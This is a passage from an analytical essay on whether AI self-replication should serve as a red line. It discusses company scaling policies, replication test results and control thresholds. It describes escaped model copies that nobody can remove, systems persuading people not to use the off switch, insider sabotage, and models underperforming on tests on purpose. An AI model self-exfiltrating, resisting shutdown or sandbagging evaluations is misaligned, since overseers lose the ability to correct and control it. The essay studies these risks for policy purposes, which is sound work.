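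People would also have to notice the replicators and respond. They have a poor record of noticing, as the seven-month delay at Anthropic shows, but a better record of responding. Ji thought it reasonable to consider autonomous spread because of what the public had learned about rogue AI activity over the previous three months, and Digital Trends links the companies' calls for a slowdown to the same incidents. Those incidents served partly as a warning, without leaving a population of copies behind. This weakens the case for welcoming early replicators, because people can apparently learn a similar lesson at less risk.

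Defenders would learn something from each round of removing replicators, but the copies they failed to catch would remain, much as an incomplete course of antibiotics can leave resistant bacteria. A weak replicator is a useful warning if people can eradicate it afterwards, but otherwise it adds to the threat. Researchers can get some of the same practice from contained experiments such as Guan and colleagues' simulated company network, where they can delete everything at the end.

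### What the loss of the off switch adds to the risk

The defenders argue that a lasting disaster requires something to go seriously wrong and people to fail to correct it in time. Self-replication may not affect the chance that something goes wrong, but they argue that it raises the chance that people will not correct it in time.

How much self-copying raises the risk of a lasting disaster depends on how often people would have corrected the failure without it. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of going seriously wrong, and people correct only 40 per cent of failures once copies have escaped. The risk of a lasting disaster is then 6 per cent. If people would have corrected 95 per cent of failures with the system still on its developer's servers, the risk without escape is 0.5 per cent, and copying makes it 12 times higher. If they would have corrected only 45 per cent, the risk without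 escape is 5.5 per cent, and copying adds half a percentage point.

An off switch can be useless even if the system cannot copy itself, because it helps only if someone knows there is a failure, has the authority to act and is willing to use it. In Christiano's slower story and in Kulveit's, people still have the switch but depend too heavily on the system to turn it off. A persuasive system could talk the people it works for out of using the switch, and a dictator would not want to use it. Self-replication therefore removes the remedy for some failures, but in others people have already lost that remedy.

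In Mackie's example of a house fire, copying is more like disconnecting the sprinkler than like the short-circuit. A missing sprinkler is neither necessary nor sufficient for the house to burn down, because a house with a working sprinkler can burn down and most houses without one never catch fire. It is still sensible for an inspector to check the sprinkler, especially in a house where it would have worked. Similarly, people who trust developers and governments to keep control of approved systems have more reason to defend the red line than people who expect that control to fail anyway.

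## The defence that self-copying is a usable warning threshold

Some defenders of the red line on self-replication accept much of what critics say about where the worst dangers lie. They answer that companies and governments need a line somewhere, and that testers can check for self-copying and rivals can agree on it. A limit can be useful without marking the point where danger begins. Countries set a legal blood alcohol limit for drivers because police can measure it at the roadside and drivers know it in advance, even though some people drive badly well below it.

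### Four uses of one line

Replication plays four different parts in the debate:

- In a threat model, replication is a step that leads to harm. Segerie treats it this way when he describes copies that nobody can remove.
- As a proxy, replication stands in for abilities that are harder to test. A model that can rent a server, install software on it and recover from its own errors is probably good at other things too.
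- As an upper bound, replication helps testers to rule danger out. A system that can't make a copy and keep it running is probably too weak to do catastrophic harm on its own.
- As a point of agreement, replication gives rival states a line that both can describe and recognise, even if they disagree about where the danger starts.

Evidence against one of these uses need not count against the others. If escaped copies turned out to be a minor nuisance, the threat model would fail, but a model's ability to copy itself might still be a sign of other abilities. The upper bound requires only that any system able to cause a catastrophe by itself could also copy itself, even if the copying isn't dangerous. This is a claim that the ability is necessary, limited to catastrophes that a system causes without a position or resources that people have given it.

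### A benchmark that people took for a threat model

Ngo thought that people had mistaken autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) for a threat model. In a comment on Segerie's post, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, he wrote that ARA "was originally introduced primarily as a benchmark rather than a threat model", meaning that it roughly correlates with other dangers and is easier and more concrete to measure. He added that "Paul", presumably Christiano, regretted how much people had come to treat ARA as a danger in its own right. METR's 2023 paper may have encouraged this, because it proposed tests but also sketched a future with millions of self-sustaining copies.

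The opponent who worried about rogue agents during a pause thought Ngo understated ARA's value as a test. On this view, a model that fails at ARA can do little direct harm, but one that succeeds would need only moderate skill at improving itself, or at training successors, to become alarming. Testers would struggle to rule out the many ways of doing either, so ARA is a sensible place to stop.

Ngo accepted that failing at ARA rules out most danger, but only because the bar is low. Most people could manage the tasks needed to buy computing power, he wrote, whereas the more plausible catastrophes involve hacking at or above expert level. He therefore expected a wide gap between models that could pass an ARA test and models that could cause a catastrophe. When his opponent objected that ARA would take the skills of a decent software engineer, Ngo conceded that this was probably right but stood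 by his general point.

The 2026 experiments support Ngo on narrow self-copying, since small open models have copied themselves and are plainly not about to take over the world. They are weaker evidence about ARA as a whole, because nobody has yet tested a system that has to fund its own operation and survive determined attempts to remove it.

The participant who doubted that anyone could easily shut down rogue agents suggested a higher bar. If a model clearly could not manage the hacking and concealment needed to avoid an easy shutdown, that would be a fairly strong argument that it posed no threat. Ngo's opponent replied that a developer might give a model very wide permissions inside the company with few controls, and the model could then do serious harm even if it would fail on its own outside. Ngo's opponent did not think this risk especially large, but the participant agreed that the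 claim had been too broad and limited it to rogue agents operating independently.

After that correction, a reassuring result on a replication test is still some evidence about the risk of escape, but not about the risk of sabotage inside a developer. A company that cited such a result as a reason to let a model run its research unsupervised would be misusing the test.

### How Anthropic changed its threshold

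Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, linked a model's abilities to the safeguards it needed. A model reached AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", according to a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that quotes the policy. Reaching this level triggered a requirement for stronger protection against theft and misuse, but Anthropic could still build and sell the model.

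In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the trigger with a "checkpoint". Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then run more tests and specify safeguards in more detail, and it aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so by the time a model reached the checkpoint. Reaching it did not automatically require the higher level of protection.

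Anthropic explained in the changelog that it had adopted the ARA trigger as "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, would not call for ASL-3 safeguards. Ngo had made a similar point five months earlier about a benchmark standing in for a danger. A critic in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the company had not explained the change. That is a little unfair given the changelog, but Anthropic gave only its conclusion and not the assessment of threats behind it.

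Anthropic said that falling short of the checkpoint was enough to show that a model had not reached a new threshold for automated AI research. The company also saw the engineering tasks as possible precursors of full autonomous replication. So one proxy replaced another, and the new one measured a skill that AI companies test anyway because customers pay for it.

According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the 2024 policy contained nothing on self-exfiltration, scheming or control beyond a passing mention of replication. The older policy had aimed at "containment", which was supposed to cover a model's escape as well as theft by outsiders. On this reading, the company dropped the aim of containment as well as a numerical threshold that it considered too low.

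### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the later versions

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* made a similar change, splitting what the company had called Model Autonomy into three parts. OpenAI tracks one of them, AI self-improvement, by testing models for the ability and requiring safeguards once they cross a set level. The other two, ARA and the ability to carry out long tasks without direction, became "Research Categories", for which OpenAI develops threat models and tests but sets no level that would hold up a release.

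OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it has a plausible path to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The relevant ability must also be measurable, the harm must be new compared with what people could do in 2021, and its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that its threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough, but did not say which criteria they failed. A defender of the red line could answer that replication fits the criterion about remedies better than most dangers do, since people might be unable to remove the copies.

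OpenAI's definition helps explain the decision. ARA counts in the framework only if a system could cause severe harm by surviving, copying itself, gathering resources and breaking the law without using abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere. Hacking is one of those abilities, so a system that breaks into other computers to copy itself would largely come under cybersecurity. That leaves replicators that cause severe harm without hacking, biological weapons or self-improvement, and it is hard to say what one would look like. OpenAI left open the option of tracking ARA later.

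According to Clymer and colleagues, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also addresses the risks of AI systems improving AI, as do the policies of Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. None of the four thresholds in version 3.0 is about replication. Two are about chemical and biological weapons, one is about models with opportunities for serious sabotage, and one is about automated research. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, also has no replication threshold, and it renames the sabotage threshold "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". Anthropic still considers escape, which was one of the eight routes to catastrophe in its February risk report. But in its August report, it judged that catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment was unlikely to come from customers' use of its models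 compared with its own internal use.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as a risk that arises when people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An escaped population of copies would count, whether the model, a thief or a careless employee had made them.

### Whether the companies lowered the line as ability rose

Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* accuses both companies of relaxing their rules in the same twelve months that Palisade's measured success rates rose sharply. The table shows the policy changes beside the results, with Palisade's figures for Claude dated by each model's release.

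| Date | Policy | Measured ability |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic makes early signs of replication a trigger for ASL-3 | – |
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns the trigger into a checkpoint | – |
| December 2024 | – | Two open models copy themselves on request |
| April 2025 | OpenAI makes ARA a Research Category | – |
| May 2025 | – | Opus 4 installs a working model in 6% of runs |
| November 2025 | – | Opus 4.5 does so in 16% of runs |
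| February 2026 | Anthropic's new policy has no replication threshold | Opus 4.6 does so in 81% of runs |

Live in the Future gets the timing mostly wrong. Anthropic dropped the automatic trigger seven months before it released Opus 4, and OpenAI changed its categories a month before that release. Only the rewrite of February 2026 falls within the twelve months, and the automatic trigger was already gone by then. Live in the Future also estimates a success rate of about 40 per cent for late 2025 as a step towards its prediction of 95 per cent by early 2027, but Palisade's own figure for Opus 4.5 was 16 per cent.

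The broader complaint is correct. Both companies downgraded replication between 2023 and 2026, while success rates rose in tests by the AI Security Institute and Palisade. A company that sets a trigger, watches its models approach it and then decides the trigger was too cautious invites suspicion, even if the decision is right. Live in the Future blames commercial incentives, because the skills that let a model replicate also let it write code and run computer systems for customers. That suspicion is reasonable, but the policy documents don't contain enough evidence to confirm or refute it.

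Restoring the 2023 trigger might have changed little at Anthropic, because by February 2026 the company was already applying ASL-3 protections to guard against the danger of chemical and biological weapons. But those protections are aimed mainly at outsiders, and a model trying to copy its own weights from inside the company would be more like a disloyal employee. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security has to withstand (Anthropic, 2026).

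### Six cases

Any warning threshold will sometimes raise an alarm when there is little danger and sometimes fail to raise one when there is a lot. The next table applies two versions of the red line to six cases. One version bans copying without the principals' approval, and the other bans the ability to self-copy at all. An alarm is correct if the case could plausibly lead to catastrophe, so an alarm can be false even if the system does real damage.

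| Case | Could it lead to catastrophe? | Ban on unauthorised copying | Ban on the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worm with no AI model | No | Correct pass | Correct pass |
| Small model spreading across home devices | Very unlikely | False alarm | False alarm |
| Commercial agent that starts instances when its owner tells it to | Not by copying alone | Correct pass | False alarm |
| Leading model that escapes and copies itself | Possibly | Correct alarm, but late | Correct alarm |
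| Misaligned model at work inside its developer | Possibly | Miss, unless it starts a hidden instance | Correct alarm, for the wrong reason |
| Approved assistant that wins over powerful people | Possibly | Miss | Miss, if it is poor at technical work |

An ordinary computer worm doesn't cross the threshold, but only because the red-line texts are about AI systems, and most countries already have laws against releasing worms. A small model that copies itself onto home devices is a harder case. The devices' owners would want to know about it, and it might be the harmless early warning that some people hope for. But if a government had said that self-copying meant catastrophe was near, it would have raised a false alarm, and people might take the next warning less seriously.

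For the commercial agent, the table assumes that the owner has downloaded an open model, so each new instance is a full copy.

A ban on the ability to self-copy would probably cover a misaligned model working inside its developer, because a model trusted with AI research can usually set up software on a server. The same is true of a well-behaved model with the same skills, so the warning would not help anyone tell the two apart. Staff would probably respond with measures against escape, which do little to stop sabotage inside the company.

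Each ban is right in three of the six cases. The ban on the act misses the two dangers that arise under people's own authority. The ban on the ability misses fewer dangers but also prohibits a useful product. Nobody knows how often each case would come up, so the score can't show which ban is better overall.

### What the line is worth after open models have crossed it

Open models have already copied themselves in tests and nobody can recall them, so a literal ban on the ability has failed. The upper bound still holds in principle, but it is less useful than it used to be.

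Suppose that testers examine 100 new models a year, and that two of them could each cause a catastrophe acting alone. If only ten of the 100 can copy themselves, including those two, a self-copying test rules out 90 models and leaves ten to study closely, of which one in five is dangerous. If 80 can copy themselves, the test rules out only 20, and one in 40 of the rest is dangerous. The test flags both dangerous models in either case. These numbers are invented, but they show why a low threshold becomes less useful as more models reach it.

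Testers could raise the threshold to full autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), in which a system has to support itself financially and withstand attempts to shut it down. That would separate models better, but the test would be much less simple. Someone would have to act as the people trying to shut the system down, and no responsible tester would release it on the open internet to see whether it survived. Supporters of the threshold value it for being easy to measure, but that is true mainly of the simple version, which many models now pass.

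Results also depend on who does the testing. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had swapped the placeholder tasks named in its policy for different tests of autonomy, and that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's best performance. It judged the risk from these lapses to be small.

A proxy also becomes less reliable when someone has a reason to manipulate the result. If release depended on a replication test, a developer could train a model to refuse the test's tasks or do them badly, without reducing its general abilities. The model might also hold back without being trained to. OpenAI's framework has a Research Category for models that perform differently on safety tests than in real use.

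### Forbidding the act or the ability

Few companies would now accept a ban on the ability to self-copy, because they would have to remove skills that a model needs for ordinary programming or stop selling models that have them. The ability would make more sense as a trigger for duties, as in Anthropic's 2023 policy. A developer whose model could copy itself would have to protect the weights, watch for unexplained use of its processors and test whether the model ever makes copies unasked. If the alarm proved false, the company would have taken some unneeded precautions but could still sell the model.

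A ban on unauthorised copying places almost no burden on honest companies, because they have no use for copies that escape their control. Its weakness is that it can be enforced only after someone notices a copy that already exists. A law also cannot punish a model, so it would have to make the developer or the operator liable, and lawmakers would have to decide which of them is responsible when a criminal has downloaded an open model and told it to spread.

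The testing rule and the liability rule work better together. Tests of whether a model can copy itself would show a developer when to guard against escape, and liability if the model does copy itself would give the developer a reason to guard against it properly.

### Lines drawn at AI-led research or internal use

In his exchange with Ngo, Segerie granted that ARA might be an early place to draw a red line, but he wanted one in place before AI reached human level. He called ARA "one of the last arbitrary red lines before everything accelerates". Critics of using ARA this way would rather draw the line where they think the danger is, and most of the companies' recent thresholds do this by referring to AI that does AI research.

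OpenAI attaches a heavier consequence to self-improvement than any it has published for replication. If a model could fully automate AI research, or speed up progress fivefold for several months, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A threshold like this handles the six cases better than one based on replication. It would not flag the small model on home devices or the commercial agent. It would probably flag the model inside its developer and any escaped model strong enough to compete with the leading companies, but it would still miss the persuasive assistant.

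But the research threshold is much harder to measure. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later its rewritten policy dropped the lower threshold. It kept a higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one, alongside the new threshold for opportunities for sabotage. In April Anthropic had to clarify that it meant faster progress in AI's abilities, not more productive researchers.

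In 2024 a model could cross Anthropic's research threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. By July 2026 it had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, unless the pace of AI progress had doubled, plausibly because of automation. Critics who complain that companies move their thresholds as models approach them could cite this change at least as well as replication. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds that would trigger milder versions of the same safeguards. A replication test could be one of these, though the company doesn't suggest it.

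A threshold based on internal use depends on what a developer lets a model do. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings applies to models that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting alone and for subterfuge. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of this kind than models it has already publicly analysed, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days. An inspector with access could check much of this by listing which systems the model can change and how often a person reviews its work.

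Without such access, outsiders have to trust the company. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that a second framework Anthropic wrote for regulatory compliance contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since set out principles for AI legislation that would fill this gap, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained a new leading model or used it internally, independent evaluators would have access similar to employees', and regulators could block internal use. Amodei also wants limits on recursive self-improvement, but none of the five principles Mathur lists is about replication.

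Self-copying still has some advantages over these other lines in agreements between rival states. Governments want AI to speed up their own research, so a limit on AI-led research would require them to give up something valuable, and neither side can easily see inside the other's laboratories. An escaped model, by contrast, would be a nuisance to both. Any government can also run the same replication test on an openly published model and compare its results with a rival's, although testing closed models would depend on the developer.

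The wording of the threshold matters because a military might want an AI worm as a weapon. A rule against *unauthorised* copying would allow a worm that the military had authorised. The Beijing scientists' stricter wording would forbid a worm that spread without human help, so states that want such weapons would have a reason to prefer the looser wording.
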